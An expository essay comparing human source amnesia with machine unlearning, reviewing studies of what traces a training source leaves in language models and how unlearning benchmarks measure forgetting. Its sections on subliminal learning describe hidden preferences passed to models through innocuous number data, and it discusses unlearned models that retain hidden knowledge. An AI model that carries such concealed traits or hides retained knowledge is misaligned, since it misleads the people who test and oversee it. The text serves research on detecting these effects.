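Both models then allow for guessing. A person who does not remember an item guesses that it is old with probability *Gi*, and a person who does not remember the source guesses source 1 with probability *Gs*. For an item that really came from source 1, the probability of a correct answer is

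Item-Source: *Di* *Ds* + *Di* (1 − *Ds*) *Gs* + (1 − *Di*) *Gi* *Gs*

Source-Item: *Ds* + (1 − *Ds*) *Di* *Gs* + (1 − *Ds*) (1 − *Di*) *Gi* *Gs*

Suppose two groups each study 100 items. In the Source-Item model, both have a *Di* of 0.60, but *Ds* is 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B. Group A retrieves 50 whole episodes and finds 30 of the other 50 items familiar (60 per cent). Group B retrieves 20 whole episodes and finds 48 of the other 80 items familiar (also 60 per cent).

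The Item-Source model starts from all the items that a group remembers. Group A remembers 80, so its *Di* is 0.80, and it knows the source of 50 of those 80, so its *Ds* is 0.625. Group B remembers 68 and knows the source of 20, which gives 0.68 and 0.294. In general, with the Source-Item values on the right:

*Di* (Item-Source) = *Ds* + (1 − *Ds*) *Di*

*Ds* (Item-Source) = *Ds* / [*Ds* + (1 − *Ds*) *Di*]

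| | Group A | Group B | Apparent deficit in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-Item model | *Di* = 0.60, *Ds* = 0.50 | *Di* = 0.60, *Ds* = 0.20 | Source only |
| Item-Source model | *Di* = 0.80, *Ds* = 0.625 | *Di* = 0.68, *Ds* = 0.294 | Item and source |

These data don't favour either reading, because when people can give only three answers, both models can reproduce the same results and so fit equally well.

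The Source-Item model can make frontal patients appear to have better than normal memory for facts whose episodes they have forgotten. Imagine a group C that remembers 80 items, as many as group A, but knows the source of only 20. In the Item-Source model, its item memory is normal and its *Ds* has fallen to 0.25. In the Source-Item model, its *Ds* is 0.20, but its *Di* is 0.75, against 0.60 for group A, because it recognised 60 of the 80 items whose episodes it failed to retrieve. These numbers are only an illustration, because the frontal patients had to recall facts, whereas Cooper and colleagues built their trees for recognition. But they show that the pattern of "facts spared, sources lost" depends partly on how memory is scored.

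The choice of method also affected the results from real data. In one experiment that Cooper and colleagues analysed, people saw photographs of objects on the left or right of a scene and later judged whether each object had moved. A standard calculation from the proportions of correct answers showed that 18 older people had worse memory than 18 younger ones for both items and sources. Both trees showed a significant deficit only for sources.

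The other experiment compared 12 younger people, 12 older people and 105 older people with mild memory problems, and recorded how confident they were. This gave enough kinds of answer to tell the models apart, and the Source-Item model fitted better. Healthy ageing had no significant effect under the standard calculation. Item memory was worse in the older group under the Item-Source model, but not under the Source-Item model. Cooper and colleagues conclude that "there is no theory-neutral way of scoring data". The better fit gives some support to the idea of two kinds of memory, one for whole episodes and one for items, but they do not treat it as conclusive.

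### Why the direction matters

Even if all these doubts about human memory were settled and facts could survive without their sources, it wouldn't follow that a source can survive without its facts. Remembering a source could depend on remembering the facts that came from it, even if the facts can be remembered without the source.

Both scoring models allow for patients who recall a fact but not its source, but neither allows for someone who remembers the source and has forgotten the item. In the Item-Source model, a person can remember the source only after remembering the item. In the Source-Item model, retrieving the source also retrieves the item. A psychologist could therefore accept either model, along with every result from the patients, and still deny that anyone ever remembers a source without its item.

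The models exclude by design the possibility that someone remembers a source without remembering the item, so they could be wrong about it. The usual test cannot detect this state, because people are never asked for the source of an item they have just called new. Cooper and colleagues point this out and note that their own test might have missed, for example, someone who remembered that there was something on the left of a hotel corridor but not what it was.

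### People who remember the question but not the answer

In the 1984 experiment, patients sometimes lost an answer but kept some memory of having been asked the question, which is a closer human parallel than source amnesia. When a patient could not answer a repeated question, the experimenters asked whether either of them had asked it before. The eight patients failed to answer about 180 of the 256 repeated questions. The proportions that Schacter and colleagues report imply that the patients correctly said that slightly more than half of these had been asked in the session.

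The students did something similar. They were told to name one of the experimenters if they could not recall an answer but remembered hearing the item. At both delays, they named the right experimenter for about half of the facts they could not recall, so they must have attributed at least that many to the session.

This resembles a model that no longer produces Ana Ruiz's job but still assigns an unusually high probability to the rest of the article's wording. It differs from source amnesia, in which patients remember the answer but not the occasion on which they learned it, because here the answer is lost and some trace of the occasion remains. But Schacter and colleagues do not report how often patients wrongly claimed to have heard a question before, so some of these answers may have reflected a habit of saying yes. When patients did say they had heard a question in the session, they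 picked the right experimenter only about half the time, no better than guessing. They had also just heard the question again, and recognising it shows memory for the question, which is not quite the same as memory for the source of a missing answer.

Other researchers have asked people directly for the source of something they failed to remember. Ball (2014) describes an experiment by Cook, Marsh and Hicks in which people learned pairs of words, seeing the first word and hearing the second in a male or a female voice. At the test, they saw the first word and tried to recall the second, and if they could not, they judged which voice had spoken it. Their choices were at or near chance unless something during learning had tied the voice to the first word, such as studying the pair repeatedly or being told that the link was important. In those cases, they could have answered from the first word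 alone, without any memory of the second.

Starns, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Source memory for unrecognized items*, reported that people could identify the source of words they had failed to recognise when they believed that a quarter of the test words were old, but not when they believed that three quarters were. People who expect few old words tend to call a word old only if they remember it fairly strongly, so some of the words they called new may have been weakly remembered rather than forgotten.

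The experimenters also asked for a source after a participant missed an old word, but not after a participant correctly rejected a new one, so participants could tell from the question that they had made a mistake and could try again. In a later experiment that asked for the source of every word, people did no better than chance on the words they had missed. Further work found a very slight effect. *Context familiarity is a third kind of episodic memory* (2024) reports a related result, in which people named the right source for 57 per cent of the words they recognised with low confidence, where guessing would give 50. In people, then, memory for a source seems to survive the loss of its item only weakly, if at all, and it is hard to show that the item has really been lost.

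Priming is a better human model of a trace. People who have recently studied a word find it easier to complete when some of its letters are missing, even if they don't remember studying it. Schacter and colleagues note that priming resembles source amnesia but say the relation between the two is unclear. An experimenter can use priming to detect the effect of an earlier exposure without asking the person to remember anything, much as a developer can compare how well two models predict an article. But priming for a word may itself be a sign that the person still has the word in memory. Similarly, an indirect effect of this kind in a model might mean that the model still retains "harbour master". The developer would then have found that the fact was incompletely erased, rather than finding a trace of its source.

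### Whether a language model has anything comparable

One objection to treating models like patients is that brains and networks work differently. In people, the hippocampal system helps form memories and the frontal lobes help search them, so an injury can impair the search and leave much else intact. Language models have no known counterpart to this division, and nothing in their weights marks which changes came from the Ruiz article.

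Unlearning also differs from a stroke because a developer chooses its target. A stroke destroys tissue wherever the blood supply fails, whereas gradient ascent changes weights specifically to make the forget set less probable, and the developer can continue until the model fails the test. There is therefore no reason to expect the two kinds of damage to spare the same things.

Simulations like Plaut's show that an artificial network can lose one ability and keep another without having separate stores for them, but this doesn't settle whether the patients' case carries over to language models. Plaut's network dealt with the meanings of single words, not facts learned from documents, so it had no sources to lose. Its dissociation also depended on its particular connections and on the number of features he gave to each type of word.

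Another objection comes from Tulving's later account of episodic memory, which holds that remembering an event means re-experiencing it as part of one's own past. On this view, a patient with source amnesia has lost the ability to re-experience the session, whereas a language model never had that ability. Assigning a slightly higher probability to a newspaper's phrasing doesn't count as a weak form of it. If a user asks the model where it learned Ruiz's job and it names the port's local paper, it may only have produced a plausible continuation.

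This is a good reason not to say that a model remembers its sources. It does not rule out source traces, because the argument requires only a functional separation, which in a model would mean that some procedure can make its answers about the article's facts match those of a model retrained without the article, while other effects of the article remain. A developer can test for this without deciding whether the model experiences anything. Psychologists do much the same with people, since a participant can pass a source test by choosing "top" or "bottom" and nobody checks whether they remember seeing the screen.

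However, the reply removes the reason the patients seemed relevant. If a source trace is only a measurable effect of training, it need not resemble what the patients lost, and their loss is no reason to think that a model would keep the trace. Researchers would have to test models directly to learn whether they separate facts from source effects.

### If the patients still have the missing sources

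The patients may still have the source of a fact in memory but be unable to retrieve it. If so, they are examples of suppression rather than erasure. They would then give even less support to the idea that facts and sources are stored separately, since a patient who retains both has not shown that either can exist without the other.

Vakil, Golan and colleagues (1996) used indirect tests to look for such hidden information in *Direct and indirect measures of contextual information in brain-injured patients*. They compared 15 brain-injured patients with 19 people without brain injuries. The patients did worse when asked about the context in which they had learned something, but both groups performed better when given contextual cues. Vakil and colleagues conclude that patients can have implicit memory of a context that they cannot report.

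Vakil, Openheim and colleagues (1997), in *Indirect Influence of Modality on Direct Memory for Words and Their Modality*, tried this with a simple source question. Twenty people with closed-head injuries and 28 healthy people studied 40 Hebrew words, half printed and half spoken. They were then tested on these words mixed with 20 new ones, with some of the studied words in their original form and others in the other form. For each word, they judged whether it was old and whether they had first seen or heard it. The patients were worse at both judgements. They gave the right form for about 23 of the 40 words, compared with 25 for the healthy group and 20 expected from guessing. Across both groups combined, people recognised more words when the form at test matched the form at study, and the patients' benefit was not detectably smaller than the healthy group's.

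If patients benefit from the match as much as other people do, they must have kept some information about the form of the words. But the study is weak evidence that they do, because by its own estimate it had only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the groups' benefits in word recognition, and a 25 per cent chance in judgements of form. When the patients were analysed alone, they showed no significant benefit. Better judgements of form on matched words might also reflect a habit of choosing whatever form the word has now. The patients in the 1984 experiment seem to have had a similar habit. When they credited one of the experimenters, they chose the right one 74 per cent of the time if the same person was asking again, and 42 per cent if it was the other. Also, neither of Vakil's studies selected patients for frontal damage.

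Research on frontal patients suggests the same thing, although it concerns memory for words rather than sources. *Verbal learning in frontal patients* (2024) reports that these patients learn word lists better when someone points out the categories the words belong to. But the help may improve how they learn the list, so it does not prove that the words they had failed to recall were in memory all along.

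Even this incomplete evidence is a reason not to rely on direct questions alone when testing whether a model has unlearned something. A patient's failure to name a source is poor evidence that the memory of it is gone, and the same is true of a model's failure to name Ruiz's job. This applies whether what remains is a suppressed fact or a source trace, and a developer who detected either one indirectly would still have to work out which it was.

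### What the analogy can do

The patients' case suggests the hypothesis that removing a model's answers about an article may leave some of the article's other effects in place. A test for models could use the invented facts and the separate questions about fact and source from the 1984 experiments, along with the indirect measures from Vakil's studies. It would also need to score the case in which the fact is missing but something of its source remains, which the standard human models omit.

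The patients are not evidence for the hypothesis, because whether an unlearned model still carries traces of the Ruiz article does not depend on how common source amnesia is among people with frontal-lobe damage.

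## What a training source leaves in a model besides its facts

Training on an article teaches a model facts and also changes how well the model predicts the article's wording. It may also change the model's style, its internal response to a name, or how much it learns from later articles.

A change of this kind is a source trace only if the article caused it, and exact retraining provides the comparison. Let *m* stand for any measurement of a model other than its answers to questions about the article's facts. Suppose a developer trains the model several times with the article and several times without it. Then

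trace on *m* = (average *m* with the article) − (average *m* without the article)

The developer should count the difference only if it exceeds what chance produces between runs on identical data.

This comparison rules out some apparent traces. A model retrained without the Ruiz article might still use the newspaper's stock phrase for appointments, because hundreds of other articles contain it, and in that case the phrase is not a trace of the article. The developer should also leave the words "harbour master" out of the measurement, since predicting them well is a sign that the fact itself remains.

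A single article probably leaves only a small trace. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, an 800-token article gets about one and a half bits of a large model's capacity. If the model used all of that to predict the article's text, its prediction error would fall by only about 0.002 bits per token. Models retain much more of some passages than of others, but a developer cannot assume that any particular article is among the better-retained ones.

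Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model without a source just to check what that source left behind, so researchers use substitutes. If the model trained on the source last, a copy saved just before that stage can serve as the retrained model. Otherwise, they may compare models that trained on the same texts in different orders. Most of these experiments used models that still had the source's facts, so they show what training leaves besides facts, but not what remains after the facts are removed.

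| Kind of trace | Difference from a model retrained without the source | Possible sign in the Ruiz case |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Lower prediction error on the source's text | The model predicts the article better, even with the job title left out |
| Wording and style | More of the source's phrases, manner or subject matter in other contexts | It describes other ports in the article's phrases |
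| Time of learning | An internal signal of when training covered something | A probe shows that Ruiz's name came late in training |
| Reportable label | More accurate naming of the source on request | It names the newspaper |
| Trust | More learning from new statements that carry the source's name | It absorbs the newspaper's later claims more readily |
| Changed behaviour | A habit or preference that the source never states | It acquires a preference that has nothing to do with ports |

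### Familiarity and exact wording

A model typically gets much better at predicting a passage when it first trains on it, then slowly gets worse as it trains on other text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to test whether one model derives from another. The title compares the model to a palimpsest, a parchment scraped and written over, because later training covers earlier training without fully removing it.

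Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a passage's position in the order is unrelated to its content. Researchers took up to a million passages of 64 tokens from a model's training data, measured the probability the model assigned to each, and correlated these probabilities with the training order. Later passages tended to be slightly more probable. Probabilities from a second model, trained on nearly the same texts in a different order, showed almost no correlation with the first model's order. Facts cannot explain this difference, because both models had nearly the same facts to learn.

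The test also worked on most of the 40 or so models that other developers had made by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of data). In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would occur by chance no more than about once in a hundred million tries. The test also exposed an apparent error in one model's documentation. The developers had described the training data as free of duplicates, but the model's predictions matched the order of the version with duplicates.

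However, the effect on any one passage is tiny. The correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 means that training order accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the variation between passages. Distinguishing it from chance takes roughly 40,000 passages, and an 800-token article contains about twelve passages. The method can therefore identify a training run, but it cannot show whether that run included the Ruiz article.

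These faint effects can last a long time. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of one model's first pass through its training data after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens. Membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, relies on the same kind of familiarity.

Models also sometimes repeat exact phrases from their training data in new contexts. The researchers looked for eight-token sequences that appeared in both a model's output and its training data, and checked whether more of the matches came from late in training. They needed more than a million tokens of output before the typical result was unlikely to arise by chance. After the model trained for another 43,000 steps on other data, they could no longer detect the pattern.

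A more sensitive method compared versions of a model that differed only in the order of roughly the last 1 per cent of their training data. With the larger of two models, 640 tokens of output were typically enough to identify the version that had produced them, although results varied widely between samples. A model's wording can thus depend on the order of its training texts, even when the texts themselves are the same. However, the versions differed in the order of billions of tokens, so this result is far from showing that one newspaper's phrasing survives.

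### Style and subject matter

Traces of a source's subject matter can be much easier to find if the source dominates a stage of training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, with those of the same model before fine-tuning.

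The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. To turn the average difference into words, they inserted it into a neutral prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For the cake model, the predicted words included "culinary", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote a text about baking.

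An automated investigator built on GPT-5 used these clues to work out what each model had been trained on. It identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases when it had the clues and five chances to question the models, compared with 39 per cent when it had 50 chances but no clues.

This trace is close to the facts, since it reveals the subject of the training material but not the publication it came from. It also seems to depend on how uniform the material is. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by always leaning towards baking. When Minder and colleagues reversed the shift in activations, the models predicted the fine-tuning documents less accurately, as this explanation implies.

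Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the trace, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as of the narrow material. With equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad fine-tuning for conversation left little or no detectable trace, while fine-tuning on a realistic specialist field left traces that were weaker than the narrow material's but still partly detectable. The Ruiz article was one document in a vast and varied collection, so these results give little reason to expect a readable trace of it. A developer who fine-tuned a model on a single trade magazine would have more reason to look for one.

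### When the model learned something

The clearest evidence that a model retains something about its own training history concerns when it learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless string so that the model's earlier training could not help it identify the person. They then divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, with five passes through each group's data.

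Afterwards they asked the model about each string using a type of question that did not appear in fine-tuning, such as what the string meant, and recorded its activations. They plotted the average activation for each of the six groups in two dimensions, and the points lay close to a straight line, in the order of training. The researchers had chosen the horizontal axis to separate the first group from the last, but that did not fix the order of the four groups in between, and most other choices of axis gave the same order. Four runs with different data produced roughly parallel lines.

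Next they trained a probe to distinguish people in the first group from people in the sixth. They trained it on 80 per cent of the people and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising individual strings. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. With a model trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than guessing. Both models had the same facts to learn, so the difference must come from the order in which they learned them.

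The signal reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on a group. When the model trained on an earlier group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Fifteen passes through a group's data instead of five moved the group further in the same direction. People the model had never trained on lay at the opposite end.

A possible explanation is that the model was more confident about recent material. To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues selected people the model had learned about early and late in training, matching them on the size, spread and confidence of the model's activations and outputs. At most positions in the prompt, the matching lowered the probe's accuracy barely more than discarding the same amount of data at random. They could not rule out a subtler form of confidence, and do not know what produces the signal. The signal also appeared in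 other models of up to 8 billion weights, but always after fine-tuning on fairly artificial data.

Further training weakened the signal without removing it. The researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, which did not require it to distinguish them. The probe's accuracy in telling the first group from the sixth fell to about 63 per cent. When the data had more natural names and more varied sentences, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 60.

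A model can also learn to report this information. The researchers took a separate model that had trained on two groups in sequence, and trained it further to identify which stage a string came from. It was right for 79.8 per cent of the strings held back from this extra training. This shows that the model's own computations can use the signal, but not that they ordinarily do.

The most important result for removing an article is a much weaker one. In the experiments so far, each person belonged to a single group, so a probe could succeed by detecting when the model had learned about that person. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. For example, the model might learn someone's birth date in the first stage and their occupation in the second. The probe had to identify which stage a question had appeared in. It was right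 only about 60 per cent of the time, and the signal vanished after mixed training.

The model therefore tracked people better than it tracked each occasion when it learned about them. If several articles had mentioned Ruiz, a probe might show that her name came up late in training without showing which article had mentioned her job. This is more like a person's sense of having recently come across a name than like source memory.

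Some trace of each example may survive in a model even when it is too faint for a probe to find. By pooling a very large number of passages, Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the order of earlier passes even after later passes had reshuffled the data. A developer with only one article to check could not use such a faint trace.

### Naming the source

If a user asks a model where it learned about Ruiz, ordinary training gives the model little basis for a correct answer, because articles do not usually state their origin after every sentence. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey by Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes methods that add markers to the data or model in advance from methods that infer a source afterwards. Developers who want a model to name its sources have mostly tried adding markers.

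Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a model with 1.1 billion weights. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about several fictitious people, and gave every document an identifier. They first trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers, then used half of the documents to train it to answer questions and cite the right identifier. They tested it on the other half.

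When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite documents outside its practice set. It did better if it first had to recite the rest of the document. It also needed to see each document several times with the sentences in different orders.

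The identifiers contained the first three letters of people's surnames, so the model might have inferred them from the question. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers instead, the model still identified the right document in 39.8 per cent of the cases it answered correctly. This is good evidence that it had linked individual facts to documents, because it could not have inferred a random number from a person's name or employer. But the number was part of the training text, so learning it was much like learning another fact. The result does not suggest that a model would form such a link from an ordinary article.

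DebugLM, a more recent system, names whole datasets instead of documents. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion weights on five datasets, which covered fictitious authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous technical knowledge. Each example appeared in two forms. One had only the question and answer, and the other added a special marker before the question and the dataset's name after the answer. After training, the developer could add the marker to any question and get an answer and a dataset name.

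The DebugLM models named the right dataset in about 96 per cent of cases, averaged over the five datasets. But a separate classifier, which read only the answers and had no access to the models' memory, was right about 98 per cent of the time. It had learned what kinds of answer each dataset contained. An answer about a patient's symptoms evidently comes from the medical dataset, so the DebugLM models could also name the source correctly by recognising the subject.

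Mo and colleagues reply that their system, DebugLM, does more than recognise style. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and had the models answer with a single letter. DebugLM still identified the datasets well, while the methods that relied on the text of the answer did very poorly. But the comparison was uneven, because DebugLM also had the question and the other methods had only the letter. A classifier given the questions might have done just as well.

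They also wrote new questions about the fictitious authors, with different wording and combinations of facts, and DebugLM named the right dataset every time. But those authors appeared in only one of the five datasets, so recognising an author was enough to identify the dataset. Another test required the models to combine facts from two sources. DebugLM found both sources in over 99 per cent of cases, compared with about 95 per cent for the classifier, which is some evidence of a modest advantage.

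People infer sources too. In the shop experiment with stroke patients, the testers could detect such guesses because they had sometimes put items in the wrong shop. A comparable test for a model would use datasets that share subjects, people and style, so that only the training history could reveal which dataset supplied a fact.

### Memory for a conversation

Language models can also make mistakes about who said something earlier in a conversation, but keeping track of that is a different ability. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of whether people can tell if a memory comes from perception or imagination. They gave six models a series of word pairs in which either the user supplied the second word or the model had to produce it. The model then had to say where the word had come from.

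When asked who had produced a word immediately after seeing the word pair, all the models correctly identified every word of their own. When asked after a series of pairs, they identified 66 per cent of the user's words and 48 per cent of their own. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 76 and 38 per cent, an average of 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Much of the apparent advantage for the user's words therefore came from the models' tendency to answer "the user" regardless of who had produced the word.

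In this experiment, the model's input included the record of the conversation when it answered, and the conversation did not change its weights. A wrong answer meant the model had failed to use text it still had. A question about the Ruiz article is different because the model can no longer consult the article, and only the article's effects on the weights remain.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations show if its answer came from the prompt or from training. They first checked which names the model could recall without help. They removed those names from the prompt, so the model had to rely on its training, and left unfamiliar names in place for it to copy. Their probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65.

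The probes therefore detected something that the wording did not reveal, which DebugLM did not do in its main test. Some of their success may still come from the model's familiarity with certain names, since the familiar names were all in one condition. The probes also treat everything from training as a single source, so they might show that a model recalled Ruiz's job from training, but not whether it learned the job from a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

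### Trust in a source

A source can also affect how much a model learns from later text. If a source has proved reliable, training on a statement marked as coming from it can change the model's later answers more than it otherwise would. This is all that trust need mean in a model, whereas in people it is an attitude towards the source.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with two artificial sources, each represented by a random string. Both sources stated which famous person, such as Cleopatra, an alias stood for. During the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with one source's statements and always contradicted the other's.

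In the second stage, a model with 2.8 billion weights trained on new statements from both sources, without questions and answers showing which were correct. When it later answered questions, it relied more on the new statements from the reliable source. It had learned to predict the text of both sources equally well, so the difference was in how it used the information. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it disappeared when the source's string no longer predicted whether a statement was correct.

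The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. When the researchers asked it directly whom an alias stood for, it did even better on statements from a new source than on those from the reliable one. They could not explain this result.

The researchers also tested whether the model kept a record of which source had introduced each alias, by training probes on its activations as it processed questions about the aliases. The probes could not identify the source when its string came at the start of each statement, as in the main experiment. They succeeded only when the alias came before the string. A source can therefore influence how a model uses a fact even when a probe finds no record of the source attached to that fact, though a more powerful probe might have found one.

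A model's trust in a real newspaper would build up over many articles, so removing the Ruiz article alone would hardly change it. If the newspaper's whole archive were removed, even a model that had lost every fact in it might still learn more readily from new statements under the newspaper's name than a model retrained without the archive. The experiment does not show this, since it used artificial data and did not remove any of it.

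### Changed behaviour

Training text can pass on a preference that it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of properly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then choose cats much more often than before.

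The lists of numbers contain no facts about cats, so this is the clearest case of a source causing a change in a model that questions about the source's facts would miss. Minder and colleagues' automated investigator also identified a love of cats in the activations of a student model trained only on numbers.

However, the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact adjustment to them. If *W*₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, the new table is

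*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two smaller tables that training adjusts, and *α* sets the size of the adjustment. The rank *r* limits how complicated the adjustment can be.

The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. In one experiment on a preference for wolves, the model mentioned them in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards it did so in 1 per cent at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The best rank varied between animals, and some preferences, such as one for dolphins, did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights, whereas the training-order signal appeared with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

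Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in Llama 3.1. They conclude that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for the open models they tested. The conclusion is less certain for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

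The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers was trained and tested with the same system prompt. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, it mentioned wolves in only 13 per cent. Another student, trained with a different system prompt, mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in fewer than 1 per cent under the first student's prompt. A developer who tested this second student only under the first student's prompt would have missed the preference.

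## What tests of factual recall show about an unlearned model

A developer who has tried to remove the Ruiz article will usually start by asking the model about Ruiz. Researchers have standardised such checks in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of data and questions for comparing unlearning methods. TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, all from 2024, are still in use. Two of them test more than factual recall, because they also compare the unlearned model with a retrained one.

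### What the benchmarks measure

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from these pairs. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

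One of TOFU's scores, the truth ratio, measures whether a model still favours the correct answer even if it no longer gives it:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. If the wrong answers average 0.05 and the correct one gets 0.2, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still assigns the correct answer a higher probability. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a model trained only on the other authors. A result near 1 means the test found no difference, but with two forgotten authors it uses only 40 questions and could miss one. TOFU therefore compares unlearned models with a retrained one, but only on the probabilities they assign to possible answers. Its training data are the questions and answers themselves, so there is no separate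 article whose effects could remain after the facts are removed.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. In one example, which closely resembles the Ruiz case, an article reports that the MP Stuart McDonald has become his party's treasurer, and the model is asked what position he has taken. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts, so they cover only part of what each text contains. To score verbatim memory separately, *MUSE* gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. To score privacy, it uses membership inference and compares the result with a retrained model's. The remaining scores measure how well a method preserves other knowledge and handles large or repeated removal requests.

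*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers hazardous knowledge instead of private or copyrighted text, using multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The developer tries to lower the model's accuracy towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing, without harming its general knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained simple probes on the model's internal layers, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measured forgetting on WMDP by accuracy alone.

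| Benchmark | What the developer removes | Measures of forgetting | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Answers to questions | Yes, on the truth ratio |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | Answers, exact text, privacy leakage | Yes, in the privacy score |
| WMDP | Hazardous subjects | Multiple-choice answers | No |

WMDP comes with papers and documents to use as a forget set, but a model may have learned the same material elsewhere. Researchers also apply their methods to models that others have already trained on web text, so they have no retrained model for comparison. WMDP tests whether a developer can remove a subject rather than a source. In normal use, it relies on questions alone. Several newer tests also rely mainly on a model's answers, but their questions are more searching.

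### How a recall score can mislead

TOFU and MUSE both use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference answer is "Ana Ruiz was the harbour master of the port". The false answer "Ana Ruiz was the mayor of the port" contains seven of the reference answer's nine words in order, so it scores 78 per cent. "She ran the harbour" is roughly right but scores 22 per cent.

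Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of 360 responses and found poor agreement. When a language model was given the question and the reference answer and judged whether each response was correct, its judgements agreed almost perfectly with people's. Singh and colleagues also point out that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that has forgotten everything can get half of them right.

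A very low score can be misleading too. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that several methods scored far below a retrained model on TOFU because their answers were mostly nonsense. A retrained model's fluent guesses usually share some words with the correct answers, so the target score is seldom zero.

The wording of the question also matters. Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each question in a new test on little-known historical facts. They asked each paraphrase alone and again after three unrelated questions and answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Measured recall rose by up to 43 per cent for unlearned models. It also rose by 31 per cent for the original model, so some of the increase reflects the extra attempts.

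Rewording questions can even reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) rewrote questions about Harry Potter and US senators to name people or things that the original wording had left implicit. This kind of rewording raised recall from 0.11 to 0.69 in a model trained to give generic continuations in place of the facts, but lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other outputs. The two methods looked about equally good on the original questions, but gradient ascent looked far better on the rewritten ones. When Shah and colleagues made other questions less specific, recall fell after the first method and rose after gradient ascent.

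Paraphrased questions still test a fact in the same direction. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster with three kinds of question. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle.

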